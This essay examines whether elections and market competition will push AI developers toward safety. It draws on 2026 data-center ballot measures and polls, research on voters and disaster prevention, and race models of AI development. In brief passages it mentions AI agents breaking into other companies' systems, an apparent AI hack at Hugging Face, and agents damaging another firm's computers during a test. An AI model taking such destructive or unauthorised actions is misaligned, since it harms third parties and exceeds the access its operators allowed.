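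Voters could also call several issues crucial. About half said this of government corruption, about half of the cost of living, and about a third of the war in Iran, according to *US midterm elections* (Sen, 2026). Together with the share for data centers, these add up to more than 150%. When pollsters made people pick one issue, few chose AI. An NBC poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the main reason for 1% of votes, its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

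| What the pollster asked | Share giving this answer |
|---|---|
| Would you oppose a new data center in your community? (exit poll) | 76% |
| Were data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote? (exit poll) | 56% |
| Were they crucial? (exit poll) | 23% |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC, October) | 3% |
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |

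A reader could cite the second row to argue that AI decided the election, or the last row to argue that it did not. The low figures probably understate AI's importance. As Reason points out, people worry about data centers mainly because of electricity prices, so a voter angry about them might tell a pollster that her top issue was the cost of living. The high figures overstate AI's importance, because respondents can call something a major factor without having to choose it over other issues.

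Neither kind of question shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. Most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against the facilities, which gave voters less of a choice on the issue. It may also be that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to raise the subject.

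Political scientists use candidate-choice experiments to separate such explanations. They show each respondent pairs of invented candidates whose party, experience and policies vary at random, and ask which one the respondent would vote for. If adding support for AI safety testing raised a candidate's share from 50% to 53%, the three-point increase would be the effect of that position, because it was assigned at random. Real candidates consider their voters when choosing positions, so researchers cannot make this comparison with the November results.

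### A governor changes his mind

Politicians can change policy because they expect an issue to sway many voters, even if it sways few. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, after public opinion had turned, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. The decision mattered well beyond Texas because the state accounts for about a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate that Reuters cited and The Free Press Journal repeated.

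Abbott acted before anyone had voted, which suggests that fear of voters was enough to change his position. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took both shifts as signs of growing public resistance, though he told the same webinar that he had not seen either campaign's private polling. Abbott lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium, while Shapiro won. These two results are weak evidence of whether changing position helped, because the election involved many other issues.

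The reversal counts against the second premise, but Texas did not fully carry out Abbott's promise at first. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the state shut down its automatic permit system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after the announcement. Public Citizen could check because permits leave a public record and a data center is too large to hide. Voters would find it much harder to check whether a governor had kept a promise that developers would test their models thoroughly. Politicians might therefore respond to public concern about AI models with announcements alone.

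### Forty-one local votes

On the same day, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centers. Most reports count 41 measures and say the side opposed to development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. Some headlines less exactly describe all 40 as new restrictions. The side opposed to development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for large industrial projects.

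Other reports give different totals, mostly because they used another list or went to press early. A tracker run by the firm Redbud Consulting listed 45 measures. Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that the list drew on local reporting and election offices as well as on Ballotpedia, the source of the count of 41. By early the morning after the election, 33 restrictions had passed, six more looked likely to pass, one had failed and five places had reported nothing, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Reason reported that day that the industry had won two contests, but the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which had complete counts for all 41, shows that it won only one.

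Across all the ballot measures on data centers, 77% of voters opposed the facilities, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that the village of Perry approved restrictions with 87% of the vote and Sunbury approved a ban on large facilities with 79%. Citizens, not officials, initiated more than half of the measures.

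These places were not a random sample of the country, since residents usually organize a ballot measure where a project has already angered them, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato, a libertarian think tank, defends communities' right to refuse data centers but worries that politicians will use the results to justify a national ban. Selection cannot explain most of the opposition, though. In the ABC poll, 72% of Americans opposed a new data center in their own community. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building them, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

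Many of the measures also fall short of a ban. A common type limits how much electrical power a data center may use, typically to 25 megawatts. Others impose a pause of, say, 180 days, require voters' approval or merely advise officials. A few are much stricter. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have approval, so WVXU expects most of those in Ohio to go ahead.

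Ballot measures are better evidence than polls of what people will give up, because a town that refuses a data center loses the money it would have brought. The research foundation of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimates that data centers will have brought $40 billion of investment to the state by 2030, along with jobs and tax revenue. Earlier in the year, CBS News found that more people thought a data center would be good for local tax revenue than bad, so many voters probably knew they were turning money away. But people in Perry can still use the same chatbots, because the computers that run them are somewhere else.

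### From data centers to frontier models

Opposition to data centers would most clearly refute the second premise if it were really a demand for safety rules on the most capable models, and there is some evidence that it partly is. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the webinar that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centers soulless, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

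The reasons people give most often for opposing data centers are more ordinary. Ohio residents told WVXU's reporter about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. These are good reasons to object, and a local rule that limits the harm a data center does to its neighbors may be necessary even if AI itself is harmless. But someone who objects to the noise would presumably accept a quieter building, whatever the AI models inside it could do.

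People also organize against data centers in a way they do not against AI models. A data center benefits users and shareholders everywhere but harms the people who live next door, so the neighbors have the concentrated interest, whereas with a dangerous model the developers do. The 40 local victories show that residents can defeat a rich industry when the harm is visible and close to home, but they give little reason to expect similar victories when the harm is neither visible nor local.

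Many voters still see serious risks in advanced models. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, which is roughly what happened at Hugging Face, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. One in three saw a high risk of human extinction. These answers suggest that the public would be sympathetic to a politician who proposed safety testing, but they are not evidence that she would lose many votes by failing to propose it.

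Limits on data centers are a poor substitute for safety rules. A 25-megawatt cap limits how much electricity a building uses without regulating what a developer does with it, and a company can build in another state or country. Cato notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia. If enough places refused data centers, computing power would become scarcer and AI might progress more slowly, but the shortage would hold back careful and careless developers alike. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect existing data centers to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents, which could benefit their owners.

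These votes give some support to Amodei's complaint that public concern has focused on the wrong targets. People who fear too much regulation can also cite them as evidence that public pressure may produce rules that turn away investment without making AI safer. But both conclusions depend on what the voters were trying to do. If they wanted to keep their bills down and their streets quiet, they may have chosen the right target.

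### Chatbot users as political allies

Voters are also customers, and this may give AI companies a source of support that critics overlook. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that companies such as Amazon and Google have "platform power", which comes from the people who depend on them for goods, services or information. When a government threatens to restrict a platform, its users take the company's side, and politicians who expect this leave the company alone. Platform power differs from lobbying because the company may not have to do anything, and it weakens when events lead people to think of themselves as citizens rather than consumers.

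In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the number of Uber's cars, so the company added a feature to its app that showed riders the long waits it predicted under the cap. Riders complained to the city, which dropped the plan. The city imposed a cap in 2018, after concern grew about congestion and drivers' pay.

AI companies now have enough users to make such a campaign possible. In July 2025, 60% of American adults used AI to find information at least some of the time, and about 40% used it for work (WTOP News, *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling*, 2025). In the Fox News poll that December, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points since June.

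Young adults use AI more than older adults but view it less favorably, which is some evidence against the idea that using AI turns people into allies of the companies. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and 80% of adults under 30 opposed a local data center, compared with 69% of those aged 65 or older. The comparison is imperfect because young and old people differ in other ways, including how much of their working lives AI might disrupt. Frequent users might still be friendlier to AI than other people of the same age.

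The ABC poll shows signs of the split between consumer and citizen that Culpepper and Thelen describe. Half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. Voters may not yet rely heavily on AI, however. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 43% of voters polled in April 2026 said AI made no difference to their personal lives. Some participants in Buchanan's focus groups were unmoved when they heard that data centers power services such as Netflix and GPS navigation. They said those services already worked and questioned why more data centers should be built.

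That reply shows why the data center votes are a weak test of platform power. Nobody expected to lose a service by voting against a building. Users would be more likely to rally to a company if a government took away a chatbot they relied on for work or school. Many proposed rules for frontier models would not take away anything people already use. A rule that requires developers to test a new model before release, for example, delays a product people have never used, and few would notice the delay unless the company told them what they were missing.

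## Why elections can under-reward prevention

Voters who worry about a danger may still fail to reward officials who prevent it, because nobody can see a disaster that did not happen. Suppose a city has a 2% chance of a serious flood each year. A mayor's four-year term passes without a flood about 92% of the time (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92), so a mayor who spends nothing on flood walls is usually not blamed for it. Over 50 years the chance of at least one flood is about 64%, but the mayors who skipped the walls may have retired by the time one happens.

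Now suppose walls would halve the yearly risk to 1%, so a careful mayor would have a 96% chance of a term without a flood. A voter thinks her mayor is as likely to be careful as careless, and she can observe only whether the city floods. After four years without a flood, she should raise her estimate that the mayor is careful from 50% to 51%. A flood should change her estimate more, lowering it to about 34%, but most terms pass without one.

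Harsh punishment by voters would not solve the problem. The walls reduce the chance of a flood during the mayor's term by about four percentage points. If she loses one percentage point of the vote by raising taxes for the walls and would lose ten after a flood, building them saves her only about 0.4 points on average. She would have to lose about 26 points after a flood before the walls were worth building for electoral reasons alone.

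The problem shrinks as disasters become more common. At a 20% risk each year, only 41% of four-year terms would pass without one. Elections should therefore do more to reward preventing frequent accidents, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, than preventing a rare catastrophe.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward prevention, using results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for the national result in each election, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods would not distort the comparison. They separated federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness,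 such as flood control and earthquake planning.

Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and wear. The standard error of their estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total. These figures are averages, and the next project would probably prevent less damage per dollar, since governments tend to start with the most urgent ones.

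Federal spending matched the electoral incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent five cents, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly meant to prepare for terrorism.

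Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but several of their tests suggest that voters did not simply forget preparedness spending. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the year before an election should have affected their votes more than earlier spending, but it did not. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term also won no votes, so credit going to the wrong president was not the only problem. Voters did not respond to the largest projects either.

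Voters rewarded relief spending only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it served a whole community, such as by clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending also paid for shared benefits, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward prevention that helped them personally. This matters for AI because a safety rule benefits everyone a little and pays no one directly.

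### Why a rational voter might punish prevention

Voters could under-reward prevention without being short-sighted. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more, because they cannot easily tell useful prevention from waste or corruption.

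An example much cruder than Gailmard and Patty's model shows how this can happen. Suppose one mayor in five is corrupt and always builds a flood wall, because the contractor is a friend. Honest mayors build a wall only when the city needs one, which happens in one term out of five. Voters cannot judge the need themselves. Out of 100 mayors, 20 corrupt ones and 16 honest ones will build walls. A voter who sees a wall going up should therefore conclude that her mayor is more likely than not corrupt (20 out of 36, or 56%), even though most mayors are honest.

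An honest mayor who understands this may not build a wall the city needs. If most honest mayors do the same, nearly all the mayors who still build walls are corrupt, which makes building one look even worse. Voters know they are getting too few walls, but no voter can get more of them by rewarding a mayor who builds one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people think this way. In the game described in *Who Do You Trust?*, players acting as citizens could contribute money to prevent a disaster. Another player, the leader, knew how much prevention cost and could exaggerate the figure. In some versions, the leader profited if citizens gave too much. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, citizens in those versions trusted the leader less and contributed less. This was a sensible response to the leader's incentives, but it left everyone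 less protected.

If voters are short-sighted, the natural remedy is to let someone with a longer view decide, such as an agency with a protected budget. But if voters reasonably suspect waste, such an agency could make them more suspicious, because it answers to nobody. They need a way to check whether the spending is useful. In the flood-wall example, an independent engineer could announce whether the city needs a wall. If she says it does, honest and corrupt mayors would both build one, so voters would have no reason to think worse of a mayor who did.

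AI rules raise the same suspicion. A licensing rule might protect the public from dangerous models, or mainly protect large developers from smaller competitors. A voter who cannot tell which has a good reason to withhold her support, even if she thinks AI is dangerous. Independent testing of the risks would help her more than warnings about the future.

### Impatience or doubt

Voters might also undervalue prevention because its benefits come late. Political scientists long assumed that voters care less about distant benefits, but few had tested this when Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews began their experiments. Writing for Good Authority, a political science website, they describe asking people about a pension reform with immediate costs. Some respondents read that without the reform the program would face a crisis in five years, and others read that the crisis would come in 40 years. Support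 was nearly 20% higher in the five-year group.

People might prefer the earlier benefit because they are impatient or because they doubt that the later one will arrive, and their survey answers would look the same either way. Suppose a perfectly patient person thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a future government will break the promise. She would value a benefit due in 40 years about half as much as the same benefit due in five (0.98⁴⁰ ÷ 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.49). Someone who fully trusted the government but valued a benefit 2% less for each year of waiting would make the same choice. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard survey questions tend not to separate the two motives.

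Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, concluded that much of citizens' bias toward the present comes from uncertainty about the long term. In the pension experiment, respondents were less willing to pay for distant benefits because they were unsure they would receive them. So a government might win support for a long-term policy by making its promise harder to break, for example by putting the money in a fund that later politicians cannot use for other purposes. Urging voters to be patient would not make them more certain of receiving the benefits.

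Delay may be less of an obstacle for AI safety than for pensions. Some researchers think a catastrophe could come within a decade, which is closer to the experiment's five-year version than to its 40-year one. Doubt is a bigger obstacle, because voters have to believe that the danger is real and that the proposed rule would reduce it. If no catastrophe follows, they will not know whether the rule worked or was never needed.

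### Risks too rare to learn from

Some dangers are so rare that no voter, and perhaps no society, has experienced them. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls their neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, until they ruin it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, explains that societies can overcome the tragedy of the commons by learning from experience to act together. Fishing towns, for example, can see their catches shrink and agree on limits while some fish remain.

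A rare catastrophe may give no early warning, such as the shrinking catch that alerts fishers to overfishing. A city with a 2% yearly flood risk can expect two floods a century and will probably learn to build walls. If a disaster has a yearly chance of one in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that a century will pass without it. Yet if it would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times that of a familiar hazard that kills 100 people every year. A voter who judges risks by how easily she can remember examples will worry about the familiar hazard and overlook the larger one.

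Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason than uncertainty for acting in advance. Governments can often correct a policy made under uncertainty, but not when the first mistake may leave no chance to correct it. He also notes that the public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has seen, such as a recent accident, while experts worry more about rare catastrophes.

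AI only partly fits this pattern. In the ABC poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, so they are not neglecting the danger, though they may not vote on it.

Even people who have lived through a disaster can come to give less priority to protection against another. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the comparison exaggerates the fall.

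Vivid disasters can also produce too much prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggest that Americans may have paid too much attention to airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Wiener warns that precautions against rare catastrophes need careful analysis because a badly chosen one may itself create a catastrophic risk.

### Evidence that voters do want prevention

The main challenge to this pessimism is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, in which Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results, not what voters wanted. Voters who would reward a president for strengthening levees cannot do so if they never hear about the levees. Relief spending gets publicity because it follows an event that is already in the news.

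In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults by Gilens and colleagues, 69% said the government should prioritize spending on disaster prevention, and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of waste keeps voters from supporting it. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. The preference for prevention persisted when respondents were given counterarguments, and it appeared again in a second survey in 2023, after concern about Covid had declined.

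To test whether these answers were just polite agreement with the proverb about an ounce of prevention, Gilens and colleagues asked an open question about disaster spending before mentioning prevention or relief. About 30% of respondents brought up prevention, nearly as many as brought up relief.

They also asked each respondent to rate hypothetical governors running for re-election. Some had increased spending on prevention or relief by raising taxes and cutting other programs, while others had refused to increase it. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It also raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

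That result is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, which may be because the survey told every respondent exactly what the governor had done. Real voters learn about prevention only if someone publicizes it, and they weigh it against the candidate's party, the economy and other concerns. Respondents knew whether they had supported the governor in the last election, but they did not have to choose between him and an opponent. The experiment therefore shows that voters would credit a governor for prevention if they knew about it, but not how many would change their vote.

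Ballot measures, which test what people will pay for, also suggest support for prevention. Gilens and colleagues found that state legislatures put 11 referendums devoted to disaster preparedness on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums proposed by legislatures over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put the approval rate for preparedness below the average, but the results are hard to reconcile with a public that cares only about relief.

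In 2006, California's Proposition 1E authorized $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. It won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for levees hundreds of miles from there. Los Angeles voters were willing to pay for protection that would mostly benefit other people. It probably helped that Hurricane Katrina had shown them what happens when levees fail.

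Politicians may also be able to make preparedness visible before a disaster. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in planning how to use them. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than in others. They call the finding only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was later credited with helping to limit the damage from that earthquake.

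If voters want prevention, governments must underfund it for some other reason. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. They also suggest that officials listen to small, vocal groups. Flood victims who want help will call their representative, but the people a levee would save don't know they will need it. If so, the pessimistic argument is wrong about what voters want, but its conclusion could still hold, because officials act on what they think voters want and on the demands they hear.

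Publicity can change officials' behavior. In another study that Gilens and colleagues cite, local officials became more willing to support a substantial tax increase for repairs after learning that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Democratic governments also vary substantially in how much they invest in the long term, as Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*. All of them hold elections, so elections alone cannot explain why some invest so little.

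In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, who co-wrote the survey study, tells officials that voters are unlikely to turn against prevention if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project and officials explain what it is for. AI safety rules could win support from both parties, since most voters in each want more regulation. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Most people already know what a flood does, so a governor can explain a levee in a sentence and show it to them when it is finished. A politician defending an AI rule has to describe a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and may have to ask voters to accept that they will never get to try some products.

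## Why competitors do not restrain themselves

The argument's third premise is that AI companies will not limit themselves if voters do not reward prevention, because a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that keep going. This can happen without anyone being greedy or reckless. A chief executive may believe the whole industry is moving too fast and still decide that her own company has to keep up.

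### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

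The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins without causing a disaster
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a successful rival

Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, don't know their own skill or each other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises to 67% and its expected payoff to 0.54, while the other team's payoff falls to 0.33. The other team therefore cuts its safety too, and both keep lowering safety until neither gains by going further.

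The two teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. Cutting it by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the expected gain is 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases the cut would raise the chance of disaster by 0.01, so the expected loss is also 0.005. In general, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

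The race cuts each team's expected payoff to 0.25, half of what it would get if both were careful, and raises the chance of disaster to 50%. Two selfish teams would therefore welcome a rule that forced both to be safe, although neither would follow it alone.

The next table applies the model's formulas to other cases.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
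|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. So does a higher µ (skill matters more in deciding the race), because teams then gain less by cutting corners. More teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

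Knowing how skilled the teams are also raises the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has to skimp on safety, because it would almost certainly lose if it were careful. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so with e = 1 a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance. AI developers are somewhere between knowing only their own skill and knowing everyone's. They can see from public rankings how good their rivals' released models are, but they can't see what those rivals are still training.

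### When the competitors are countries

A government that limits its developers while a rival does not is in the same position as the careful team. The usual argument against American restrictions is that they would give China the lead. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Trump and the newspaper both treated a slowdown as something that would help the other country.

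The AI race may include more than China and the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, so there are fewer serious competitors than that count suggests.

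The China argument is weaker the larger the American lead is, because a country far ahead can slow down somewhat for caution and still stay ahead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, though DeepSeek's success after California's 2024 veto is a reason to doubt that such leads last. Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

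In the race model, such controls can raise or lower safety. Suppose they increase the American lead from 0.30 to 0.36, but also increase the hostility between the two governments, e, from 0.5 to 0.65. The leader's safety then falls from 60% to 55%. Nobody can measure either quantity for real countries, so the example shows only that a longer lead does not guarantee more caution.

People also disagree about e, which measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with an AI disaster. Someone who fears that a disaster would kill everyone will find it hard to believe that a Chinese success would be equally bad. But if the worst accident someone expects is an expensive cyberattack, they may easily believe that Chinese dominance would be worse, which would put e above 1, outside the range the model covers. So two officials could agree about how likely an accident is and still disagree about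 whether to race.

The argument applies only to restrictions that slow a country down. A requirement to protect models from thieves would help the United States keep its lead. Amodei thinks a slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the United States would stay ahead only if its lead were longer than the slowdown or China slowed down too. Amodei's claim that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the lead depends on one of these conditions. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not limit either side.

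### Where the race model is weak

The model assumes that precautions make a team's AI less likely to fail if the team wins, but never help the team finish first. In *ai arms race*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that AI needs some safety to work in the real world at all. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a commercial version of this objection in September. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he said that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

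He is right about harms that fall on the customer. A programming assistant that deletes its user's files will not sell, however early it reaches the market. But customers have little reason to leave a company because its model could help a stranger design a virus, or because its agents damaged another firm's computers during a test. Preventing externalities like these still mostly slows a company down and costs it money.

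The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams instead share the market in each round in proportion to their speed. If a team is caught skipping precautions, its careful rival takes the whole market for that round. Suppose the reckless team is twice as fast and precautions cost a tenth of the market's value. The careful team then earns more per round if its rival has more than about a 33% chance of being caught. By raising that chance, inspectors and whistleblowers could make precautions the more profitable choice, so even executives who care only about profit would have a reason to take them.

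In some versions of the model, including the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), only teams that skip precautions bear the risk. This describes a ruinous scandal better than a catastrophe. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also bore their own risk. They played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Unsafe choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, so players' appetite for risk could not fully explain them.

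These players were not running companies, which have boards, lawyers and reputations to consider. But they suffered the full consequences of their own unsafe choices, while an AI developer passes much of the danger on to other people. The experiment suggests that warning executives about the danger may not be enough to restrain them if they still fear being overtaken.

### A race that nobody wins outright

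*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that the winner takes all. In its model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a large commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are tied. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three.

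Gan's main example covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same research share for all three to maximize their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

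To see why they race, Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. The answer for a racing laboratory is:

(number of laboratories × discount rate) + (sensitivity of the prize to timing × number of rivals × the prize's share of the industry's value)

With his numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule it is 0.25%, the cost of receiving the same money a month later. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference. The other 7.5 points come from the wish to take the prize from someone else, and they disappear under a common rule because one of the three gets the prize anyway.

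Gan set the sensitivity of the prize so that the laboratories in his model would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that real companies are in one. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

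One company can still reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve, and the careful company would probably lose the prize. Having fewer competitors would also reduce the risk. With only two companies, each would spend 11% of its computing power on research, and the risk would be 53%.

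In Gan's model, laboratories that published every discovery immediately would slow down as much as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how capable rivals are makes a race more dangerous, but Gan's model is about sharing the discoveries themselves. Real companies would not get the full benefit of openness, because they publish late and keep a good deal back, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

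### What the companies gave up in 2026

The leading developers' conduct in 2026 gives evidence both for and against the premise that competitors do not restrain themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. In February, Anthropic dropped the policy's unconditional pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

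This is close to the race model's prediction that a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The change is more significant because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. It is not necessarily cynical, though. If pausing alone achieves only a quarter of what a joint pause would, a company might reasonably restrain itself only when others will too. But if every company reasons this way, none will act first.

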